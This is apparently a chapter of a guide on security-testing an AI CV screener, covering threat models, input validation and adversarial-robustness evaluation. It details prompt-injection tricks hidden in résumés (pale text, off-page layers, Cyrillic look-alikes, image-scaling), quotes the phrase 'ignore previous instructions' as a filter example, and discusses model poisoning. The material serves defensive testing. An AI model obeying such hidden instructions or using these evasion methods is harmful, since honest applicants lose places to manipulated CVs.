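For generative systems, NIST lists four kinds of attacker access: control of the training data, control of the model, control of documents or other resources that the model reads, and the ability to send queries. If the provider built its screener on a freely downloadable model, an applicant may know every parameter of that model but be unable to change any. He also never sees his score, so he has less information than the usual black-box attacker, who receives the model's predictions.

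NIST accepts that testing cannot rule out every attack, but argues that it can make a successful attack take more effort than attackers can manage. The provider therefore has to state how much effort it expects attackers to make, in time, skill, money and number of attempts. One applicant might spend an evening on an attack, while a business selling guaranteed places on shortlists could spend months on one and reuse it for thousands of customers.

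Providers have good reason to let testers work with full knowledge of the model. Secrecy often fails to protect a model, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct a working equivalent from its answers, or develop an attack on an open model and then use it on a closed one. Testing only against weak attackers can also make a system look more secure than it is. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences tested only against fairly weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke them. A tester with full knowledge may also find in days what an outsider would need months to discover, which matters to a provider with a launch date.

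Critics reply that such tests overstate the real risk. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical, and it cites theoretical results suggesting that copying a model's behaviour can be prohibitively hard. It also cites a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". Gradients are calculations on a model's parameters that show which changes to an input would move the output most. Few job applicants will calculate them, and most who cheat will probably paste in a sentence from a web forum. NIST also reports that hardening a model against attacks can reduce its accuracy and fairness, so a provider that overreacts to a laboratory attack could score honest applicants less accurately.

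Tests with full knowledge of the system give an idea of how bad an attack could get, and tests with a realistic attacker's knowledge give an idea of how likely it is, so both can be useful. If skilled testers with full knowledge rarely succeed, the provider can skip most tests in which the attacker knows less, though a few crude tricks are still worth trying. If they often succeed, the provider needs the realistic test as well. In a hypothetical case, synonyms chosen with full knowledge might lift 60 of 100 unqualified CVs into the top 20, and synonyms chosen blindly only 4. The provider should record both figures, each with the attacker's level of knowledge.

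Realism is a much weaker reason to withhold details of the defences from testers, because attackers can easily learn them. An applicant who hears that the parser deletes white text will try pale grey text instead. Testers should therefore always know what defences they face, even when they play an attacker who knows nothing about the model.

### What the catalogues offer

Catalogues of known attacks help a provider notice any it has missed. NIST's catalogue gives each type of attack a definition, an identifier and references to research. It has one part for predictive systems, which classify or score things, and another for generative systems, which produce text or images. The CV screener uses a generative model for a predictive job, so its provider needs both parts. NIST's index lists evasion only in the predictive part and indirect prompt injection only in the generative part.

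NIST's catalogue excludes conventional cyberattacks, which other catalogues cover, so it has no entry for a PDF that exploits a software bug in the parser. It also doesn't recommend how much risk to accept. The current edition dates from March 2025. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on one page of the index, so identifiers copied from it are worth checking against the main text.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. One technique is indirect prompt injection, defined on MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* page. Another, described on D3FEND's *LLM Data Leakage* page, uses prompts to make a model disclose private information, possibly from its training data.

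ATLAS also grades the evidence that a technique works. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) page explains that "feasible" means the technique has worked in research. These grades need care because the lack of a case study is weak evidence that nobody is cheating. If thousands of applicants each cheat once, there may be no single incident to write up.

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, counts 84 techniques in November 2025, up from 66 a month earlier. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports further additions in April 2026 and a move to monthly releases. A test plan should therefore state which version it used, and a provider launching in December 2027 should check for new techniques shortly before launch.

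The OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications lists common risks. According to the security company CrowdStrike, these concern model behaviour, influence over training, exposure of context, use of tools and autonomous actions. The last two do not apply to a screener that can only return a number.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is closer to a test plan. It has a chapter on threat modelling, followed by tests for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data, so it covers the ordinary IT that NIST leaves out. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP has also published version 1.0 of an AI Security Verification Standard, which contains requirements to check a system against. Providers should cite these requirements with the version number, because an identifier without one refers to the latest text.

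### Rating the harm

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, combined with the severity of that harm. Security teams are more used to asking what an incident would cost the company. For a CV screener, the two approaches can give very different answers. An applicant who cheats costs the provider nothing, and the employer may never notice, but the applicant pushed from 20th place to 21st may lose a place on the shortlist. A provider will not find the severity of that harm in any catalogue. A CV screener hardly affects physical safety, so the main concerns are equal treatment and the protection of personal data.

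Because the shortlist has a fixed length, each unqualified applicant who cheats their way onto it displaces another person. The harm therefore grows with the number of people who use a trick, so a crude trick that spreads on social media can do more damage than a sophisticated one that stays secret. Past incidents are a poor guide to how likely an attack on a new product is, but the provider can consider how much money and effort the attack takes, what the attacker gains, and whether anyone would catch them.

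The table sets out five scenarios for the CV system. The levels of effort are invented.

| Scenario and interface | Attacker and aim | Knowledge and access | Effort | Main harm | NIST category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Malformed or disguised PDF on the upload page | Criminal who wants to run code on the server or crash the parser | Knows common parser bugs but not the model; can upload files | Minutes with a published exploit, otherwise weeks | Theft of applicants' data; applicants go unscored | None (conventional attack) |
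| **B.** Rewording that raises the score without any change in qualifications, on the upload page | Applicant who wants a place in the top 20 | Full knowledge of the model in one test, none in another; controls own CV | An evening, or months for a business | A better applicant loses a place | Evasion (NISTAML.022); black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) |
| **C.** Hidden text that instructs the model, on the upload page | Applicant with the same aim | Knows that a language model reads CVs, and knows the defences; controls own CV | Ten minutes with copied text | Many applicants lose places if the trick spreads | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) |
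| **D.** False suitability marks that enter retraining, on the recruiter's screen | Recruiter, or thief of a recruiter's password, who wants to favour one group | Knows that the marks enter training; controls marks but not CVs | Months of regular false marks | Lasting discrimination against later applicants | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013); targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) |
| **E.** Queries that reveal whether a person's CV was in the training data, through a recruiter's account | Employer who wants to know whether an employee applied elsewhere | Has the person's CV and can see scores; does not know the model | Hundreds of queries | Loss of privacy, perhaps retaliation at work | Membership inference (NISTAML.033) |

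Scenario C probably deserves the most attempts, because it takes few resources and is easy to copy. Scenario D is slower, but it affects everyone who applies after the retraining, including applicants to other employers if the provider trains one model for all its customers.

Scenarios D and E depend on how the provider trains its model. The system that Punzi and colleagues describe uses an outside supplier's model without further training. A provider that did the same could drop D and most of E. Some of E would remain because the supplier may have trained its model on CVs from the internet, and the provider would have to ask the supplier whether it did.

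### Deciding what to leave out

The initial list of scenarios is long even for a small system. Six interfaces, five attackers, three aims and three levels of knowledge make 270 combinations. The provider can discard most of them because the attacker cannot reach the interface, then merge those that exploit the same weakness, keeping the one with the strongest attacker.

The provider should also check the remaining list against the Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists the AI-specific sources of risk that Articles 9 to 15 implicitly address. They include model poisoning, which none of the five scenarios covers. Downloading the model from a well-known supplier and comparing the file's cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) with the published one would not rule out poisoning. That check can show that nobody altered the file after publication, but not that the original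 was clean. Further training may not remove the poisoning either, as NIST cites research in which hidden behaviour in a model survived it. The provider should therefore add a sixth scenario or record model poisoning as an unresolved risk. Under ETSI's standard, it would also have to tell the employers who use the system about any threat it could not resolve.

An attack can reasonably be left out if the interface it needs does not exist, an engineer can settle the question by reading the code, or the harm would be trivial. It is riskier to leave out an attack because it seems to hurt only the provider's business, as when a competitor copies the model. NIST warns that copying a model is often a step towards other attacks. Here, a copy would give applicants the full knowledge assumed in the stronger version of B.

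The provider should record the reason for each omission and what would make that reason invalid. For example, a provider that leaves out D because it does not retrain the model must add D before retraining for the first time.

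## How are input validation and sanitisation tested?

Input validation means checking an input against stated rules and rejecting it if it breaks them. Sanitisation means changing an input to remove or neutralise dangerous content before the model receives it. ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, uses "sanitisation" for both, but testers should distinguish them because they fail differently. A validator may accept a dangerous file or reject a harmless one, while a sanitiser may leave dangerous content in place or damage a harmless CV without anyone noticing. The standard requires developers to repeat these checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback, and the provider of the CV-screening system makes such revisions every few months.

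### The checks in order

The table lists seven checks for the CV system, each with an input the system must accept and one it must block or sanitise. The examples are invented.

| Check | Must get through | Must be stopped or cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Sender and rate** | Thirty students at one careers office upload CVs within an hour | One sender uploads 500 versions of a CV in ten minutes |
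| **2. File type and size** | A two-page PDF of 300 KB | A program renamed "cv.pdf" |
| **3. Safe parsing** | A PDF from an old word processor, with small format errors | A PDF whose pages refer to each other in an endless loop |
| **4. Conversion to one standard form** | The name "Zoë", which software can store in two ways, with the same result for both | A sentence broken up by characters that take no space on the page |
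| **5. Schema (the permitted fields and data types) and range** | A CV with no phone number, if that field is optional | A job that ended in the year 2091 |
| **6. Plausibility against the training data** | The CV of a beekeeper who became an accountant | A restaurant menu |
| **7. Output, before the system ranks anyone** | A score of 0 or 100 | A score of 140, or a sentence instead of a number |

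Values at a limit need their own tests because programmers often handle them incorrectly. If the system accepts files up to 5 MB, the tester uploads one of exactly 5 MB and another one byte larger.

The order of the steps also matters, because a rule that searches for forbidden phrases will miss one that contains zero-width characters (which take up no space) unless the system removes them first. Rate limits matter most where the sender can see the result. Applicants never see their scores, so a limit on the upload page mainly prevents overload. On a recruiter's account, a limit also slows down anyone who submits hundreds of CVs to learn how the model scores them.

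### When the check and the model see different inputs

The main fault to look for is a check that examines a different version of the input from the one the model receives. An attack can then get through even though every check works as designed.

Invisible text in a PDF is an obvious example, and *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists many ways to hide it. Besides using white or tiny letters, an author can place words outside the visible page, cover them with a picture, put them on a switched-off layer or use a font that draws every letter as a blank. Programs can extract different text from the same file. Murray found that pdftotext, a common extraction program, ignored switched-off layers and text beyond the page's outer boundary, but that ChatGPT could read both when it received the PDF itself. A provider that checked the output of pdftotext and then sent the original file to such a model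 could therefore miss text that the model would read. The CV system is safer because its parser passes on only text, but the provider would have to repeat the tests if it switched to a model that reads PDFs directly.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden content in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Over 90% of those cases contained only material such as lists of skills, with no instruction to the model. In the longer of the two data sets, the rate peaked at about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025, although the abstract describes the practice as increasing.

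One of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues built starts with simple rules, such as flagging text smaller than 4 points or text whose colour is less than 15 units from the background on the red, green and blue scales. Testers can easily check such rules with values just above and below each threshold. On a white page (255 on each scale), a very pale grey with 246 on each is about 15.6 units from the background, so the colour rule misses it, though few readers would notice the text. The tester then has to find out whether another rule catches it.

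Look-alike characters cause a similar mismatch. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, gives the Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" different numbers although they look the same. A filter that searches for "ignore previous instructions" will miss the phrase if one "o" is Cyrillic, while a language model may well interpret it correctly. The usual Unicode conversion, called NFKC, turns the single character "ﬁ" into "f" and "i" but leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) therefore adds a step that replaces look-alikes with Latin letters and deletes invisible formatting characters.

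An attacker can hide a picture in an image so that it appears only when software resizes the image. Suppose a program shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 400 by keeping every tenth pixel in every tenth row. Only 1 pixel in 100 survives, and an attacker can set those pixels to form a written instruction. A person who opens the original sees a portrait, but the model receives the instruction. Resizing methods that average over all the pixels make this much harder. The CV system is exposed only if images reach its model. If they do, the check has to examine the resized image.

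The same test works for all three examples. The tester records exactly what the model receives, then compares it with what the check examined and with what a person sees on the page.

### Fuzzing, differential testing and metamorphic testing

ETSI's technical report *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) describes several methods that suit these checks. It covers machine-learning components on their own and leaves out integration testing, which examines how components work together. This omission matters because a mismatch between the check and the model is an integration fault. Testers can fill the gap by applying the methods to the whole path from upload to score.

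Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of damaged inputs to see what breaks. For the PDF parser, it goes like this:

1. The tester collects valid CVs made with many different programs.
2. A tool makes small random changes to them, such as flipping a few bytes or altering a stated length.
3. The parser opens each changed file in an isolated environment, with limits on time and memory.
4. If a file makes the parser run code that no earlier file reached, the tool keeps it as a starting point for further changes.
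5. The tester saves every file that causes a crash or a hang, and runs it again after each repair.

ETSI (2024) also describes a version of fuzzing for neural networks, which changes images or text instead of raw bytes. Its inventors, Odena and Goodfellow, used it to find numerical errors, where a calculation inside the network returns "not a number".

A crash during fuzzing is clearly a failure, but a wrong score is harder to recognise. Testers often have no test oracle (a way to determine whether a result is right) for CV scores, because nobody knows whether an applicant deserves 71 or 76. Asking recruiters helps only a little, since they disagree with each other. The other two methods avoid this problem by comparing results.

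In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to a second system that should produce the same result, and investigates any disagreement. For example, two PDF parsers should extract the same words from the same CV, apart from line breaks. ETSI warns that the second system has errors of its own, so a disagreement does not show which system is wrong, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

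Murray's tool, PhantomLint, looks for hidden text in documents. It extracts text from a document, then makes an image of the same part of the page and reads the words in it with optical character recognition (OCR). Words that appear only in the extracted text are probably hidden. Murray credits metamorphic testing for the idea, but under ETSI's definitions the method is closer to differential testing, because it puts one document through two procedures. The tool found the hidden text in all 26 documents that Murray built to test different hiding methods.

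Metamorphic testing uses one system and two related inputs. The tester may not know the right answer for either, but knows how the two answers should be related. ETSI's example is the sine function: whatever the sine of x is, the sine of x + 2π must be the same. For the CV system, the steps could be:

1. Choose a change and state its proper effect. Saving the CV in another program should not alter the score, and adding a required qualification should not lower it.
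2. Score the original CV 20 times, because a language model may give slightly different scores each time.
3. Make the change and score the new version 20 times.
4. Compare the two sets. If the original scored between 70 and 74 and a copy with invisible text scores around 91, the test has failed.

Good relations are hard to find. A model that gave every applicant a score of 50 would satisfy both relations in step 1, so the tester also needs some that require the score to change. For instance, deleting all of an applicant's relevant experience should lower it. ETSI adds that a system must not recognise test inputs and treat them differently, which it could do if every invented applicant were called "Test Person".

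ETSI has also published TR 103 910, a broader report on testing machine-learning systems. It includes measures of correctness, robustness, bias and security, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*.

### Neuron coverage as a measure of progress

Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests have run, and stop when they reach a target. In 2017, researchers applied this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) that at least one test input activates. An input activates a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold. The formula in TR 104 066 counts a neuron only if every test input activates it. Adding tests could never raise coverage under that formula, so a provider that calculates coverage should instead count each neuron that at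 least one input activates.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined whether testing and retraining a network with high coverage makes it more resistant to attacks. The study used 100 image-recognition networks, of which 25 were originals and 75 were versions retrained on adversarial examples from three attack methods. It compared coverage with a robustness score that estimates how much an input has to change before the network's answer changes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between neuron coverage and this score was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Retraining with tests that raised coverage did not reliably improve robustness either. Dong and colleagues suggested that coverage might be too easy to achieve to separate robust networks from weak ones.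 ETSI cites this study in its warning that coverage metrics "should not be used solely".

The networks in that study were small by today's standards, but later work has not vindicated the idea. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists about ten studies comparing coverage with error detection, robustness, input diversity or fairness, and reports only a weak link with robustness. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that a leading newer measure, based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary, can fall when testers add tests. If two inputs give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding inputs that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors had proposed counting only inputs that raise the figure, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The measure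 also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

The evidence for language models comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026). Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, which suggests that coverage measures respond mostly to novelty. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial examples found slightly more of them (4.56% more according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction). Coverage worked better as a rough measure of a test set's diversity, which it tracked in most of the 33 configurations tested.

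A provider may report neuron coverage as a sign that its tests are varied, but should not offer it as evidence of security. Code coverage is still useful for the parser, which is ordinary software.

### Scenario A as a set of tests

The table shows ten tests, with invented results, for scenario A, the malformed or disguised PDF. The provider writes down the expected results before running the tests.

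| Test file or condition | Expected result | Observed result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1.** Ordinary two-page CV | System scores it | Scored | Pass |
| **A2.** Program renamed "cv.pdf" | System rejects it and tells the sender why | Rejected with a message | Pass |
| **A3.** 1 MB file that expands to 5 GB when opened | Parser stops at its memory limit; other uploads continue | Parser stopped, but 14 other CVs in the queue disappeared | Fail, unsafe |
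| **A4.** Pages that refer to each other in a loop | Parser stops after 10 seconds; staff receive the file | Parser stopped, and the system recorded a score of 0 | Fail, unsafe |
| **A5.** Harmless version of a published exploit, which tries to create an empty file on the server | No new file appears | No new file; upload rejected as malformed | Pass |
| **A6.** Valid CV with an embedded script | System removes the script and scores the text | Script removed; score unchanged | Pass |
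| **A7.** CV cut off halfway through the upload | System asks the applicant to try again | System scored the first page as a complete CV | Fail, unsafe |
| **A8.** Password-protected CV | System asks for an unprotected copy | Upload rejected with only an error number | Fail, safe |
| **A9.** Checking program switched off | Uploads wait until it is running again | Six files reached the model unchecked | Fail, unsafe |
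| **A10.** 100,000 fuzzed copies of 50 valid CVs | No crash, or at least no effect outside the isolated parser | Three crashes, all contained | Fail, safe |

A system fails safely if a fault neither lets the attack continue nor harms anyone unnoticed. Security engineers often want a broken check to "fail closed", meaning that nothing gets past it. Barach's tool supports this by returning an error code that can halt processing. A CV screener that fails closed can still harm applicants. In A4 the system stopped the attack, but it would also rank an honest applicant last, without alerting anyone, if their file had the same defect. Holding the file for a person to review avoids this.

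Test A9 is easy to forget, but checks can time out even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues ran two detectors on 83,277 résumés, and only 62,029 received a valid result from both, mainly because one detector took too long on unusually long documents. A provider needs to decide beforehand what happens to applicants whose résumés don't receive a valid result from every check.

### Counting wrongful rejections

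The provider also has to run the checks on a varied set of CVs that contain no attack, and count how many the system rejects, holds back or damages, because a filter could stop every attack by rejecting every CV.

An overall rate of wrongly rejected inputs can hide a much higher rate for one group. In a hypothetical test, the system wrongly rejects 10 of 1,000 legitimate CVs, or 1%. If 8 of those 10 come from the 40 applicants with Vietnamese names, the rate for that group is 20%. The provider should break the figures down by alphabet, accented letters, layout and the program that produced the file. It should also include CVs from people who use assistive software, since their files may have an unusual structure.

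PhantomLint gave 3 false alarms in 3,257 academic papers, or about 0.09%, but this low rate may not carry over to CVs. Two of the false alarms occurred because the OCR software misread non-English letters, and almost every recruitment document contains a name, which may include such letters. PhantomLint also checks only passages that resemble known manipulative phrases, so it would miss most hidden lists of skills. Comparing all the text on every page would catch more of these, but it would also create many more opportunities for OCR errors.

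The detectors that Zhang and colleagues designed for résumés did fairly well. The rule-based one flagged 793 of the 62,029 documents, and manual checks suggest that about 110 of these were false alarms, typically caused by decorative text, fragments of watermarks or odd headers. The other detector uses a model to compare images of the pages with the extracted text. It flagged 602 documents, about 44 of them false alarms, but took some 25 seconds per résumé, compared with just over one second for the rule-based detector. DataSentinel, a general-purpose filter for injected instructions, did far worse in a smaller test. Judging by its reported precision, it flagged more than 9,000 of 9,900 ordinary résumés.

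Sanitisation can harm applicants without rejecting anyone. Replacing look-alikes with Latin letters, as Barach's tool does, could turn a genuine Cyrillic name into a mix of two alphabets. Deleting all invisible formatting characters would alter normal Persian spelling, which uses one of them inside words. A gentler rule would replace letters only in words that mix alphabets. The tester can measure this harm by scoring honest CVs with and without the cleaning step, which is another metamorphic test.

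### Detecting unusual inputs

Check 6 usually uses an out-of-distribution detector, a program that estimates how much an input differs from the training data. The provider sets a threshold and treats any input beyond it as unusual.

Researchers often report a figure called FPR@95. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines it as the share of unusual inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold lets it correctly accept 95% of normal ones, so a lower figure is better. At that threshold, the detector also flags 5% of normal inputs, which would be 50 out of 1,000 ordinary applicants.

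Recent results suggest that detectors of unusual inputs are unreliable. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on difficult photographs from a standard image collection. The best combination of detector and image model still accepted 64.4% of the images it should have flagged. By the same measure, one model averaged 21.2% on other test sets and 65.0% on this one, so a good result on one set is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also reports that results depend heavily on which unusual samples the tester chooses, and that few researchers have verified such detectors for safety-critical uses.

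These figures are for images, and detectors may do better or worse on CVs. Even so, a provider would be unwise to let a detector reject applicants automatically, because an applicant with an unusual background may be the best candidate. The provider can reasonably use a detector to send unusual CVs to a person for review, as long as being flagged does not lower an applicant's score.

### What validation cannot decide

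Validation can confirm that a file is a real PDF, that its dates are possible and that the score lies between 0 and 100, but it cannot detect whether a well-formed input is deceptive. A false claim of ten years' experience with Python has the same form as a true one, and a score of 97 is within range even if the applicant manipulated the model to get it. Adversarial examples made by swapping synonyms would also pass all seven checks.

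In Barach's experiment, 16.7% of the injected-instruction attacks still worked with every filter switched on but no other defence. The figure is only a rough guide, because the CVs were synthetic and a simple program stood in for the language model. All the attacks that escaped detection used visible text, so an applicant who tried one would risk a recruiter reading the instruction, at least if the CV reached the top 20.

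## How is resistance to adversarial examples measured?

A CV still passes every validation check after its author swaps a few words for near-synonyms, so the result depends on how the model reacts. Testers measure a model's resistance to such changes by searching for the most damaging change an attacker could make within stated limits. Researchers developed most of the methods on photographs, where those limits are easy to state, and applying the methods to CVs takes more work.

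### The worst case within a budget

The usual definition appears in Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Take an input x that the model correctly puts in class c, a way of measuring the distance d between inputs, and a budget ε. A valid input z is an adversarial example if it lies within distance ε of x and the model puts it in a class other than c. To find one, the tester tries to solve this problem:

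maximise L(g(z), c) over all valid z with d(x, z) ≤ ε

Here g(z) is the model's output, and the loss L is a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer.

In an invented example, a lending model multiplies three features of an application by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, adds the results and a constant, and refuses the loan if the score is above zero. One applicant scores 0.08 and can change each feature by up to 0.1 in either direction. Her best attack lowers the first feature, raises the second and lowers the third, each by 0.1. These changes shift the score by −0.05, −0.03 and −0.02, a total of −0.1, so her score falls to −0.02 and she gets the loan.

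Suppose an attacker can fool a model with three features by shifting each one by 0.1, but only if every shift is in the right direction. If the directions were random, only one of the eight possible combinations would work, so random noise is a poor test of security. It becomes a worse test as the number of features grows, because many tiny shifts in the right directions add up.

The result also depends on how the tester measures distance. The example uses the L∞ norm, the largest change to any one feature. ETSI's report on security testing also lists the L2 norm, the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and the L0 norm, the number of features that differ. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the largest shift would be 0.1 × √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.06, and the lender would still refuse the loan. A claim that a model resists changes up to 0.1 therefore means little without the norm.

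The main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly even under attack. Suppose a model gets 940 of 1,000 images right, and the attack finds adversarial examples for 200 of those. Its ordinary accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 74%. Testers should report both, because a model that gets a quarter of ordinary images wrong but is rarely fooled by attacks could also have a robust accuracy of 74%.

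For a linear model like the lender's, testers can calculate the exact worst case. Neural networks have no such simple formula, so testers have to search for adversarial examples and may miss some. The robust accuracy they measure is therefore an upper limit, and a better attack may lower it.

### Attacks that use gradients

The most popular search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It requires full access to the model and works as follows:

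1. Start from the original input or from a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how fast the loss rises as each feature changes.
3. Move the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Under an L∞ budget, every feature moves by the same amount, up or down.
4. If the input has left the budget or the valid range, move it back to the nearest permitted point. This is the "projection".
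5. Repeat, often 100 times or more, and stop if the model's answer changes. If it never does, try again from another random point.

In the lending example, a single step would be enough, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes with the input, so one large step can easily fail.

PGD can fail even with many steps. Croce and Hein attribute this partly to the common choice of a fixed step size, which often leaves the search stuck at a mediocre result however long it runs. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.

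An attack can also fail because it uses the usual loss function, cross-entropy. If a model is almost 100% sure of its answer, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no gradient to follow. In Croce and Hein's tests, one image model had a robust accuracy of 79.7% against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.2% against a wider set of attacks. Dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant made the cross-entropy attack much more effective without changing any of the model's decisions.

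### Attacks that need only outputs

A provider that rents its language model over the internet usually has no gradients to work with. ETSI's report describes three ways around this:

- **Estimate the gradient.** The tester changes one feature slightly and watches the score. In the lending example, raising the first feature by 0.001 raises the score by 0.0005, which reveals the weight of 0.5. This takes at least one query per feature, so it is slow for large inputs.
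- **Search at random.** The tester tries a change, keeps it if the result moves the right way, and tries another. The Square Attack, a widely used method for images, does this with square patches of pixels.
- **Attack a substitute.** The tester trains or downloads a similar model, attacks that one with gradients, and then tries the results on the real one.

The last method works because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others, even those with different designs and training data. According to ETSI, this is also a reason to keep a database of successful examples. The provider of the CV screener could rerun its saved examples whenever it retrains the model, although the retrained model may have new weaknesses that the old examples don't reveal.

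Of the three methods, an applicant who never sees his score can use only the substitute model. A recruiter, or someone with a recruiter's password, could use all three.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that runs without tuning by the tester. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that doesn't vanish when the model's confidence is very high. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, the Square Attack, needs only output scores. AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

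In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest defences from recent papers. Of 49 models without a random component, 48 were less robust than reported. Accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8. One model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. All nine defences that used randomness also did worse than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. The papers came from leading conferences, so a provider has little reason to assume that its own first test will be more reliable.

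AutoAttack is now the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image models. The leaderboard's best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives figures from April 2026.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 94.78% | 0.0% |
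| Early defended model (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader on CIFAR-10 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Leader on CIFAR-100, with 100 classes (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The undefended model is very accurate on ordinary photographs but gets every one wrong under attack. The best defended model on CIFAR-10 still fails on about a quarter of the images, despite training on 300 million extra synthetic images. The newest listed models dated from 2024, so unlisted ones may do better.

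Most of the leading models get their resistance from adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers. This usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones of the same or similar design and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the data and the budget.

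The loss in accuracy depends on which model is used for comparison. The CIFAR-10 leader is about 1 point less accurate than the undefended model on RobustBench, but almost 6 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier that Bunzel lists. For a CV screener, the fairest comparison is with the undefended model the provider would otherwise sell, because any extra errors would harm honest applicants.

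### Why weak tests mislead

A defence can block an attack by hiding the model's gradient, without making the model more reliable. The adversarial examples still exist, and a different search method can find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can obscure a model's gradient. The defence may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that the gradient points in a different direction each time. Or it may pass the input through so many stages that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

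In the CV system, gradients cannot pass through the parser or through a filter that replaces look-alike letters. If a tester ran PGD on the whole system, the attack would stop at the filter, and the results would look excellent even if the model were vulnerable. A better approach is to attack the model directly, turn the result into a real PDF and check whether the attack still works after parsing.

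Testers look for these warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- One large step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks that see only outputs work better than attacks that use gradients.
- Random changes succeed where a gradient attack found nothing.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes, although it could then replace the input entirely.

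One defence on RobustBench shows the second sign. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced this to 40.0%, but the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. Later testers repeated the Square Attack from 30 different starting points, added one more run of Auto-PGD, and got 7.4%.

Passing all five checks is reassuring but not conclusive. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that some defences based on random noise hide their gradients without showing the usual signs. Against such defences, the tester should average many gradient calculations at each step. When Croce and Hein averaged 20, one defence's score fell from the reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

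To check whether an attack used too few steps, the tester doubles the number of steps, adds new starting points and sees whether robust accuracy keeps falling. If it does, the earlier figure was too high. If accuracy stops falling, that is only limited evidence that the attack used enough steps, because accuracy also levels off early when projected gradient descent (PGD) uses a badly chosen step size.

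The remaining problem is that an attack may not take the defence into account. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations inside a trained network, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, enough to top the CIFAR-10 ranking. Testers then used a smoother approximation of the suppressing step when they calculated gradients, and the score fell to 73.10%, just below the leader's. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made for the model it was built on.

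RobustBench treats standard and adaptive attacks as complementary. Standard attacks make models comparable. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be fully standardised, because each one depends on the defence. A provider that has built its own filter will probably need a custom attack as well as the standard ones.

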